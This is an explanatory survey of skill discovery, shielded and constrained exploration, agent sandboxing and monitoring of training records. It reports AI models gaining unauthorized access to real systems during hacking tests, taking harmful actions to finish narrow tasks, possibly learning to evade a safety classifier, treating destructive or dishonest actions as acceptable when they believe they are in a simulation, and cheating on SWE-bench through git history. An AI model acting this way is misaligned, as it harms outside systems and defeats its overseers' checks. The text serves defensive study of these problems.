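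METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction; Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) takes into account the size of differences between states. It replaces mutual information with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. METRA defines the distance between two states as the minimum number of time steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This works even when the agent sees only camera images, where a difference in pixels may have little to do with physical distance.

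The method trains a network φ that turns each state into a point in a small space, often with only two dimensions. The label z is a direction in that space. The policy and φ together maximize

E[ Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z ]

subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of states that are one step apart. Each term in the sum measures progress in direction z during one step. The intermediate positions cancel, so the total depends only on where the attempt starts and ends. Since no step can cover more than one unit, two poses a single step apart can differ by at most 1, while a room 40 steps away can be worth up to 40 (if z has length 1). In DIAYN, four poses and four rooms could earn the same reward. In METRA, the rooms can earn far more.

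Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods on five simulated robots, mostly with eight training runs each. Only METRA learned a range of ways to move around on a four-legged robot and a humanoid from 64-by-64-pixel images alone. Methods that simply seek new states did poorly on the harder robots, because a robot with many joints can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. For the walking robots, the score counted the areas of floor each method reached, so it suited a method that favours long journeys and gave no credit for unusual behaviour in one place.

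METRA can treat a change that is hard to undo as minor, which matters when a designer is looking for hazards. Distance in φ is the same in both directions, but an agent may need one step to knock a vase off a shelf and have no way of putting it back. METRA's constraint uses the shorter of the two travel times, so it places the two states at most 1 apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it less of a problem in their test environments, where the robots can undo most movements. They suggest replacing the distance with one that differs by direction.

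Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the claim that METRA had left mutual information behind. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They write Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s) and start from a known lower bound:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[ Δ · z ] − E[ log E[ exp(Δ · z′) ] ]

The first term measures how well each step matches the active label. The second subtracts how well the step matches labels z′ drawn at random. They show that METRA trains φ on an approximation of this whole bound but trains the policy on the first term alone. They call the second term "anti-exploration". It grows as Δ gets longer, so leaving it out gives a reward that keeps rising as the agent moves farther through the space.

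They tested both halves of this account on Ant. METRA explored as widely as before when they trained φ on the bound itself. Their own simplified method, contrastive successor features (CSF), leaves the second term out of the policy's reward, and it failed to discover skills when they put the term back. Without the term, CSF roughly matched METRA on most of the six test environments, with ten training runs in each.

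So METRA does fit within the mutual-information framework, but only with an added incentive to explore. According to both papers, maximizing mutual information alone can leave much of an environment unvisited. Zheng and colleagues found that METRA's software enforces the one-unit limit only on average. The squared step length averaged 0.988 but varied between steps, so METRA's distances track time steps only approximately.

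### What the skills have been good for

An early test of whether such training helps with later tasks was discouraging. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has four tasks for each of three simulated robots (a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and an arm). Agents trained with each of eight methods for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps with one. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

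The best methods reached only 40–70%. When agents received exact coordinates instead of images, starting from a random network worked about as well as most of the methods. Methods that learned labelled skills, including DIAYN, did worse as a group than those that rewarded curiosity or varied data. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer training without a task reward failed to improve later results or made them worse. Laskin and colleagues measured only how quickly agents learned new tasks, partly because they found it hard to devise a general measure of diversity. The results therefore don't show how much of each environment the agents had discovered.

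*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores on the benchmark from image inputs, using a method that learns a model of the environment. It cautions that the environment is almost identical before and after the switch to a task reward, which makes the benchmark easier for such methods. This similarity is less of a drawback for someone who wants to map one particular environment before training in it, because the two environments are supposed to match.

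Newer work shows how much the discovered skills depend on what the training program measures. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, to perform 100 skills. They compared four versions of the DIAYN reward, each giving the discriminator different information. They ran every skill for 20 seconds and measured how much of the range of body velocities and tilts the robot covered.

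| Information for the discriminator | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Body velocities | 42.9% |
| Body velocities and tilt | 49.6% |
| Body velocities, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| The same as the row above, split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

Reward rose fastest with the single discriminator that had all the information, but most of the skills it produced were standing still in different poses. With 100 labels, the reward can reach log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and an agent gets as much reward for 100 recognizable poses as for 100 recognizable gaits. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, which can therefore occur even without a task reward. With three discriminators, a skill gets the full reward only if one can recognize it from velocities, another from tilt and the third from the joints.

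The best version covered 18.3% more than the runner-up, or 9.1 percentage points. The measure ignores joint angles, so it captures little of the standing robot's variety. The paper also gives only one figure per version, with no spread across training runs. Human choices guided the training too. The robot lost reward for vertical speed, for rolling or pitching, and for collisions, so jumps and tumbles may be missing only because these penalties discouraged them. The next section covers researchers who steer skill discovery more deliberately, using human preferences or penalties for unsafe behavior.

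*Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) observes that METRA's emphasis on covering ground favours fast movement and gives the agent no reason to vary its rhythm. In their method, each skill's label is a whole number L, and the skill should repeat every 2L steps. A network places the states on a circle of diameter L so that states L steps apart lie on opposite sides. The agent earns the most when each step covers 1/(2L) of the circle, a straight-line distance of L sin(π/2L). With L = 20, Ant completed about five 40-step cycles in 200 steps.

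The team then trained a controller to choose among the finished skills on four tasks with hurdles or changing ground friction. Over ten training runs, the rhythmic skills had the highest average score on all four. On the half-cheetah hurdle course they scored 3.8 ± 2.0, against 1.9 ± 0.8 for METRA's skills, and on two-legged walking over changing friction they scored 8.7 ± 1.7, against 5.3 ± 0.3 for the next-best method. However, every method in this comparison also received a reward for moving forward. In a separate experiment without that reward, the team combined its method with METRA, which finds different behaviours, and got skills with independent controls for direction and rhythm.

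The most ambitious of these systems learns skills while also learning a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns from the game's screen. Its skills are "options", which are policies with a rule for when to stop. One network learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent plays, such as which part of a building the character is in. For each feature, a second network learns one option that increases it and one that decreases it. The main network, which does receive the game's score, chooses between ordinary moves and options.

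Wayfarer also trains its features to help predict which action the agent took, which favours parts of the screen that the agent controls. Slow change alone would be a poor guide, because a countdown timer also changes slowly and the agent can't affect it. The options never receive the score, but they learn from experience that the main network gathers while pursuing it, so the task partly shapes what they reveal about a game.

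Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that are hard to explore or that delay their rewards, with five runs of 200 million frames per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play, its median score was 0.69 and its mean 0.54. It beat two established agents that also learn from one copy of a game at a time, and it roughly matched DreamerV3, which plays several copies at once and learns a model of the game. In shorter runs of 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, though its mean was 1.21 times as high.

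The individual options are more informative than the scores. In *Pitfall!*, Wayfarer never scored above zero, but after 20% of its training it had one option that crossed a deadly puddle, another that jumped over holes and climbed out when it fell in, and a third that travelled underground. In *Private Eye*, a single option reached a gun, an important item, after 6% of training. Reaching the gun with ordinary moves takes about 600 correct decisions in a row.

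Some options also worked in places the agent had never seen. Lintunen and Machado took a very early checkpoint of an agent trained on *Montezuma's Revenge*, when it had experienced only the first room, and placed the character in later rooms. One option still moved right and down ladders, another moved left along ropes, and both avoided deadly skulls. They describe this evidence as anecdotal because they chose which options to show and switched off the rule that normally ends an option.

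A skill label does not have a fixed meaning, though. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same METRA label produces different paths at different points in training. The path also changed when a trained robot started from a new position, because it had always started from the same one during training and its policy had come to depend on its absolute location. The paper's method relabels old attempts to match the labels' current meanings and hides some of this location information from the policy. A designer who catalogues skills should therefore record the checkpoint and starting state for each one, and replay it from several other starting states.

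### Which behaviours a skill set leaves out

Even a perfect learner that maximizes mutual information would miss some behaviours. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves this for environments with finitely many states and actions. It describes each policy by its state distribution, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state, with earlier steps counting for more.

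Suppose a robot starts in a corridor between an office and a workshop, and stays in whichever room it enters. It has three policies.

| Policy | Corridor | Office | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the office | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Go to the workshop | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Dawdle in the corridor, then enter either room | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Mutual information equals the average divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution of all the skills. If the robot goes to each room half the time, the average is 20% corridor, 40% office and 40% workshop. The two room-going policies each diverge from this by 0.8 bits. Dawdling diverges by only about 0.15 bits, so including it would lower the mutual information. The skill set with the highest mutual information therefore contains only the two room-going policies. Yet dawdling is the best policy for any reward that depends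 on time spent in the corridor. A designer worried about the robot blocking the corridor wouldn't find that behaviour among the skills, however long the robot trained.

According to the theorem, every skill that maximizes mutual information is the best policy for some reward based on states, so the learned skills aren't arbitrary. But there can be at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, while there can be as many as |A|^|S| candidates for the best policy, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means at most 10 skills and up to 1,048,576 candidates. Any labels beyond the maximum number of distinct skills duplicate existing ones.

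The limit of |S| skills comes from counting equations. The average distribution has |S| − 1 free numbers, since its entries must add up to 1. Every skill in the best set must lie at the same divergence from that average, and the size of this divergence is one more unknown, which makes |S| in total. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills fix all the unknowns, and the equation for another skill would normally contradict the others. The proof assumes that no extra policies happen to lie at exactly the same divergence.

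Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the average distribution is the best starting point for learning an unknown task, judged by the worst case and assuming an idealized way of adapting. In the optimal solution, every possible policy lies within a finite divergence of the average, which would be impossible if some policy could reach a state that the skills never visited. An ideal skill set would therefore be useful for mapping because it would visit every reachable state at least occasionally, though it would leave out many ways of behaving in those states.

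Real systems fall short of this ideal because they use a limited number of labels and imperfect discriminators, and their networks may not be able to represent every policy. The theorem doesn't apply directly to METRA or Wayfarer, which use different rewards, but they also have gaps, such as METRA's treatment of changes that are hard to undo.

A learned skill set is therefore good evidence that an agent can do the things in it, but poor evidence that the agent can't do other things. If one of 100 skills opens a locked door from several starting states, the designer knows that the environment allows it. If none does, the door may still be easy to open for an agent rewarded for opening it. The designer can check by training an agent with that reward, and can keep an archive of the behaviours found this way. But this only covers outcomes that somebody thought to list, and Eysenbach and colleagues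 show that even training on a collection of such single-outcome rewards misses some optimal policies.

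## Limiting what an agent can do while it explores

An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try something harmful unless it is prevented from doing so. This may have no consequences in a simulator, but a real robot can break things, and an agent on a company's servers can reach machines unrelated to its task, as happened with ROME. Designers can limit exploration in several ways, but stronger guarantees require them to know more before training starts.

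| Method | What the designer must know beforehand | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Which actions to forbid in each state | The agent never takes a forbidden action |
| Shield | How the environment can respond to each action | The agent stays safe, or its risk stays low, if the model is right |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | How to recognize harm when it happens | At best, average harm stays within a limit once training has settled |
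| Guided skill discovery | Some examples of good and bad behaviour | Nothing, though harm usually becomes rarer |

### Removing actions

An action mask marks each action as permitted or forbidden in the current state. The training program sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. If a policy gives four actions probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the mask forbids the second, the other three rise to about 57%, 29% and 14%. The agent then can't take the second action even when it explores at random. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept such a mask.

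Masking harmful actions is enough when a single action does the harm, but not when harm follows from a series of permitted actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A mask that only forbids driving over the edge takes effect too late, because by then no permitted action can stop the car. To write a better mask, the designer has to work out which actions in each state still leave a way to avoid the cliff.

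### Computing a shield

A shield calculates this information. Alshiekh and colleagues start from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and treat the agent and the environment as opponents in a game. The environment may respond to each action with the worst outcome the model allows, and the agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The states from which the agent can always win form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies inside that region.

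Suppose a robot is in a corridor that ends in a cliff, with the squares numbered from 1 at the edge. The robot can step toward the cliff, step away from it or stand still. Squares 1 to 3 are icy and slope toward the edge, so whatever the robot does there, it may slide one square closer instead. The calculation starts with the cliff as the dangerous area and works backward. Each round adds every square where any action the robot chooses could end with it in the dangerous area.

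| Round | Square added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The cliff | Going over it breaks the rule |
| 1 | Square 1 | The robot may slide over the edge |
| 2 | Square 2 | The robot may slide to square 1 |
| 3 | Square 3 | The robot may slide to square 2 |
| 4 | None | On square 4 the robot can stand still or step away |

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. The winning region is square 4 and every square farther from the cliff, so the shield has to forbid only one action, the step from square 4 onto the ice. A mask that forbade only the last step over the edge would let the robot walk onto square 3, from which it could slide off the cliff.

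The model used to build a shield can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent's task is to save energy, and nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The model can leave out that relationship because it doesn't affect whether the tank overflows. The resulting game has only 602 states.

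A pre-shield masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training, but the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a replaced action. The designer can punish the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned, but the second option gives the agent no reason to stop making unsafe choices. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training. Anyone testing such an agent should record the actions it proposed as well as those it carried out, because otherwise a policy that constantly proposes unsafe actions looks as safe as one that never does.

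Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield never breaks the safety rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next.

Both proofs depend on the model. If square 4 is also icy but the model omits this, the shield will let the robot stand there. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so the guarantee no longer applies. This is a serious weakness against unspecified capabilities, because many of them rely on something the designers overlooked. The designers of the hide-and-seek game didn't foresee that agents could ride on boxes, and a safety model based on their expectations would probably have left out that behaviour.

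### Accepting a small risk

A worst-case shield can be too strict to use. For instance, no action can guarantee that a delivery drone avoids a collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough. A probabilistic shield forbids an action only if the risk of harm would exceed a threshold even if the agent acted as safely as possible from then on.

Suppose the robot in the corridor slides with a probability of 10% on each icy step, and otherwise moves as intended. Its safest course on the ice is always to step away from the cliff. If xₙ is the risk of eventually falling from square n under that policy, then

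x₁ = 0.1 + 0.9x₂

x₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₃

x₃ = 0.1x₂

The last line has no second term because the robot can stay safe once it reaches square 4. The solution is about 11% for square 1, 1.2% for square 2 and 0.12% for square 3. The risk of each action then follows from where it may lead:

| Square | Step away | Stand still | Step toward the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.23% | 1.2% |
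| 2 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 100% |

With a threshold of 1%, the robot may step onto square 3 but may not deliberately go farther. If it slides to square 2, no action meets the threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software whose pre-shields permit only the least risky action in such cases, which here is to step away. With a threshold of 0.1%, the robot may not step onto the ice at all.

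Pranger and Könighofer tested these same two thresholds in a grid world with slippery tiles near lava, where the agent also had a 10% chance of slipping. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, so its reward alone would not have shown that it was unsafe.

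Forbidding all risk can lower an agent's reward. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package in gusty wind, with shields that limited the risk of hitting a building within the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route. With the 3% and 5% shields, it still flew between the buildings, slightly farther from them, and learned faster than without a shield. The 0% shield made it fly all the way round the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

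A threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk. A robot that steps onto square 3 and tries to come straight back has a 0.12% chance of falling, but if it does this 1,000 times the chance is about 70%. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the specification allows a 10% risk over four steps, and one action carries a 10% risk each time the agent takes it. Their shield permits the action at every step, because the agent could always act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times has a 34% chance of harm.

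Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by keeping a risk budget. Taking the risky action leads to harm with a probability of 0.1, and otherwise to a state with some remaining budget v. The shield requires that

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1

so v has to be 0, and the agent can't take the action again. Könighofer and colleagues had argued against approaches that count past risks, because they are hard to compute and forbid actions on account of dangers the agent has already escaped. That objection makes sense if the aim is to finish the present attempt safely. If the aim is to limit how often a whole training run causes harm, past risks have to count.

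Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also deal with unknown probabilities. Suppose the true sliding rate is 10%, but the robot never slides in the designer's 20 tests of the ice, which has a 12% chance of happening. A shield that estimated the rate as zero from these tests would let the robot stand at the very edge. Their shield instead uses a 95% confidence interval. The interval for 20 tests without a slide includes rates up to 17%, so the shield assumes a rate of 17%.

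In variants of three simulated environments, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety with a small or moderate number of samples. The cautious shields met it, but the agents earned less reward until the designers had collected more data, and sometimes the data were too sparse to construct a cautious shield. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence for these shields than the evaluations, which used only 15 attempts each. Even 15 safe attempts would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%. The method also needs samples of every action in every state relevant to safety, including the dangerous ones, which in practice requires a simulator or existing records.

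Computation also limits shielding. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's software has to list every state individually, so it only works for small models.

### Limiting the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning needs no model of the environment. The agent receives a cost when something bad happens, and it learns to maximize its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit.

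Suppose an agent can take either of two routes. Route A earns 10 and has an expected cost of 0.2, because one trip in five ends in a collision with a cost of 1. Route B earns 6 and never causes a collision. The limit is 0.05. If the agent takes A with probability p, its expected reward is

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

and its expected cost is 0.2p. More trips on A bring more reward, so the best policy uses up the whole allowance. It sets p to 0.25 and earns 7. The agent obeys the limit and still takes the dangerous route on a quarter of its trips, which leads to about 50 collisions in 1,000 trips. A shield that forbade any action with a risk above 0.05 would never allow route A.

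The usual way to train such an agent is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a number called the Lagrange multiplier. The agent prefers route A when λ is below 20 and route B when it is above 20. At exactly 20, route A is worth 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6, the same as route B, so the multiplier alone doesn't make the agent take A a quarter of the time.

In practice the training program adjusts the multiplier as it goes along:

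λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − 0.05))

Here η is a step size. Suppose η is 1, λ starts at 0, and the agent always switches at once to whichever route is worth more. While it takes A, each update raises λ by 0.15, so λ passes 20 after 134 updates. If each update uses 100 trips, the agent makes 13,400 trips on the dangerous route and has about 2,680 collisions before the penalty changes its behaviour. After that, each update on B lowers λ by 0.05 and each update on A raises it by 0.15. The agent therefore spends three updates on B for every one on A, and its average collision rate exactly equals the limit.

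Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that such methods often work well but can't provably guarantee safety at any given time. Setting the limit to zero would eventually rule out route A, but the agent would first have to collide on A to learn that collisions happen there. Constrained learning is therefore better suited to harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as wear on a motor, than to harms that must not happen even once.

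### Steering skill discovery

Agents that explore without a task need limits too, because a method that rewards an agent for covering ground also rewards it for covering dangerous ground. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, add human judgement to METRA, the method that rewards an agent for travelling far in the direction given by its skill label. A person marks short stretches of the agent's behaviour as good, neutral or bad. COLLIE then multiplies the METRA reward by a weight w(s):

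r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The weight depends on how close the state is to the nearest good, neutral and bad examples, measured in METRA's learned space. For a state at distance 1 from a bad example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a good one, the weight is about 0.42. Swapping the distances to the good and bad examples raises it to about 1.58. The weight never reaches zero, so the agent still earns some reward for moving through a hazard.

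COLLIE also can't label a hazard that the agent hasn't visited. In tests with Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, the first labels arrived after 2,000 rounds of training with eight attempts each, so the agent had already made 16,000 attempts without guidance. This is acceptable in a simulator but would defeat the purpose on a physical robot working near a hole.

Luan and colleagues divided the floor into small cells and measured the share of visited cells that were safe. In most tests, a program applied the labelling rules, usually to 40 stretches of behaviour. For comparison, the researchers also gave COLLIE an ideal weight they had written by hand.

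| Ant's safety rule | METRA | COLLIE | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the northern quarter | 20.4% | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| Stay inside a circle | 23.9% | 80.9% | 94.3% |
| Avoid four holes | 74.7% | 90.6% | 98.9% |

Avoiding unsafe cells also made the robot's behavior somewhat less diverse. In the test with four holes, the paper's scores imply that METRA visited roughly 2,400 cells and COLLIE about 1,400, or 40% fewer. COLLIE visited fewer unsafe cells than METRA (about 130 instead of 600), but also fewer safe ones (about 1,300 instead of 1,800). Better labels wouldn't have recovered the lost safe cells, since the robot reached only about 1,300 even with the ideal weight.

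Many of the missing cells lay behind the holes. A skill is rewarded for travelling in one direction, so after going around a hole the robot carries straight on and misses the area behind it. Luan and colleagues call these areas "dead zones". Giving the skills more dimensions didn't remove them, and the researchers suggest combining the method with rewards for pure exploration. In the same test, cutting the number of labels from 40 to 10 reduced the number of safe cells minus the number of unsafe ones from 1,149 to 766. The researchers tried labels from real people in only one task, which was to stay inside the circle, and those labels worked as well as the program's.

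Guidance achieved much less in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which agents have to avoid hazards. A car learned skills among hazards whose positions changed only between experiments. Even with the ideal weight, 63% of the cells it visited were unsafe, compared with 72% for METRA. Changing the reward, even with perfect knowledge of where the hazards are, may therefore not keep an agent away from them. These figures describe skill discovery, not how often agents trained with a cost limit exceed it. Luan and colleagues also mention a 2023 method that applies Lagrange multipliers to skill discovery, but it requires someone to write the safety constraint as a formula.

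People can also steer an agent toward particular kinds of behaviour. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask a person to sort short stretches of behaviour into categories such as running and jumping, or to mark them as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these judgements, and the agent earns extra reward when a skill matches its assigned category. The method splits the skills equally among the categories, so the agent can't neglect the harder ones. In a simple navigation task with up to 16 categories, the method covered the categories more evenly than asking people which of two behaviours they preferred.

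The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels, but the method still beat one without human feedback when given only 40 labels. In a trial with real labels, researchers familiar with the task supplied 400 in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels, even though the researchers disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time.

Hussonnois and colleagues say a key limitation of their method is that it learns only skills that are meaningful to people, although they consider this desirable for alignment. The restriction is a drawback for anyone inspecting what an environment allows, because an inspection should turn up precisely the behaviours that nobody can name. A designer who plans to use guided discovery on a real machine would do well to run an unguided version in a simulator first. The simulated agent can run into hazards without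 damaging the machine, and the designer can use what it finds to write the labels or the safety model for the real agent.

### When one tool contains countless actions

Masks and shields work best when someone can list the actions. A language model may have only three tools, such as a search engine, a calculator and a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. Engineers can easily forbid the shell, but if the task needs it, allowing it also allows every command it can run. Those commands are too numerous to list, since there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible strings of 20 keyboard characters. The text of a command may not show its effect, because a command that runs a file does whatever the file contains. A shield would need a model of how the whole computer, and everything connected to it, responds to every command.

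Engineers therefore limit what the commands can affect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) sets out practices for organizations that test the hacking abilities of its unreleased models with some safeguards reduced. The company wrote them after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during such tests. An outside organization's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it needed several layers of defence but had relied largely on one, the configuration of the environment.

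The first layer is isolation. By default, a test runs in a sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The testers check this configuration before every evaluation. Repeating the check matters because evaluations often involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If a setup error exposes one run in 1,000, the chance of at least one exposure in 5,000 runs is 99%.

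Permissions limit what the agent can do with its remaining tools. A database tool can use an account that can read records but not change them, and a file tool can be limited to a single folder. The software around the model enforces these rules, so they apply whatever the model attempts. A tester can check each rule by attempting a forbidden operation and confirming that it fails. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to its sensitive data, and it blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

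Testers also examine the sandbox before a series of runs. Anthropic asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to get out, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. This is a better check than a review by people alone, because the model may find weaknesses that people miss. A failed attempt still proves less than a shield's calculation, since it shows only that the model didn't find a way out in the time available.

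Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. If a target is offline or a task is impossible, an agent will often look for another way to finish, which makes it more likely to leave the intended area even when the sandbox hasn't changed.

The next layer is a written scope. Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic recommends phrasing these as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if a fault in the sandbox makes the claim false. In the incidents, the models' prompts said there was no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

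Stating a scope in the prompt doesn't enforce it. Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that the models would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, so testers can't assume that a model will stay within the scope. They also need a monitor that checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope and ends the run if the model goes outside it.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave the test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles a post-shield, except that a trained classifier makes the decision and has not been proven to catch every unsafe action.

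If an agent loses reward during reinforcement learning when such a classifier catches it, the agent may learn to evade detection instead of avoiding the forbidden action. Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks and modified the classifier to avoid encouraging evasion. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

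Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal evaluations. In the runs that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration errors, but none of these cases compromised outside systems. Before the incidents, the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

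## Finding unexpected behaviour in training and test records

Live monitors stop only what somebody designed them to stop. Much of what else an agent does is visible only in its trajectories, and a large training run produces far more of these than people can read. If 1 trajectory in 10,000 contains some behaviour, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

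If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 trajectories, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 trajectories. When a language model plays the board game Diplomacy, one trajectory can run to 50,000 tokens, or roughly 37,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading 30,000 trajectories of that length would take one person about 37 years of full-time work.

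A random sample of records can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic searched the training records of its model Claude Mythos 5 for episodes in which the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. About 0.025% of episodes, or 1 in 4,000, fit this description. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 episodes would have a 78% chance of missing them all. Most came from a group of tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Some of these tasks had no working solution because of a flaw. If this group made up 2% of the records and contained all the cases, a random sample of about 240 records from it would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

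Software can read every trajectory, but somebody has to tell it what to look for, and it makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million trajectories contain the behaviour, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so a person who checks the flags will find about one real case in every 112 flags.

### Known faults and unknown ones

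Most monitoring starts from a list of faults. A rule might flag edits to test files, or a language model might check each trajectory against written instructions. This works for faults that somebody has already thought of.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an exploit that an AI judge missed. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. In some copies of its test environment, the project's recorded history included the later fix, and an agent could find it by running `git log`, which lists past changes. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action and asked whether anything was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It flagged the action immediately when they added a description of the exploit.

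This example involved one action and one judge, so it doesn't show how often judges miss exploits. The judge's first answer was reasonable, because programmers run `git log` all the time. The command was an exploit only because the solution was in the history, and the judge had no information about that. A better judge might not have helped without a better description of the environment.

The alternative is to search for whatever is unusual and let a person decide whether it is harmful. Zhong and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring. Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for actions that are common in one group of trajectories and uncommon in others. The groups could come from different models on the same test, or from the same model on different tests.

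### How Hodoscope ranks actions

Hodoscope splits each trajectory into single actions, such as one command and its result. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose. The summary leaves out file names and other project details, so reading a file gets nearly the same summary in different projects. If an action failed, the summary has to include that.

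A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard technique, t-SNE, then places every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together. For each group, the program estimates how densely that group's actions cover each point of the map. With K groups, the density difference for group g at point p is

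Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p)

where f_g is the density of group g and the sum runs over all the other groups. Suppose the densities of three models at some point are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04. The difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the map shows that area in red. A reviewer can click on points there and read the original actions.

Hodoscope can also put the actions in order for review. It begins with the one that has the highest density difference, then repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

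score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

The weight rises with the density difference, and multiplying it by the distance keeps the reviewer from reading similar actions repeatedly. An action with a weight of 1 that lies 0.1 units from one already picked scores 0.1, while an action with a weight of 0.4 that lies 2 units away scores 0.8, so the reviewer reads it first.

Zhong and colleagues tested this order on three sets of records. They wrote strict rules to identify clear cases of cheating and counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching one.

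| Records | Cheating that the rules counted | Share of the group's actions | First case in random order | First case in Hodoscope's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (MiniMax-M2.5) | Using the project's history | 17.3% | 6th | 1st |
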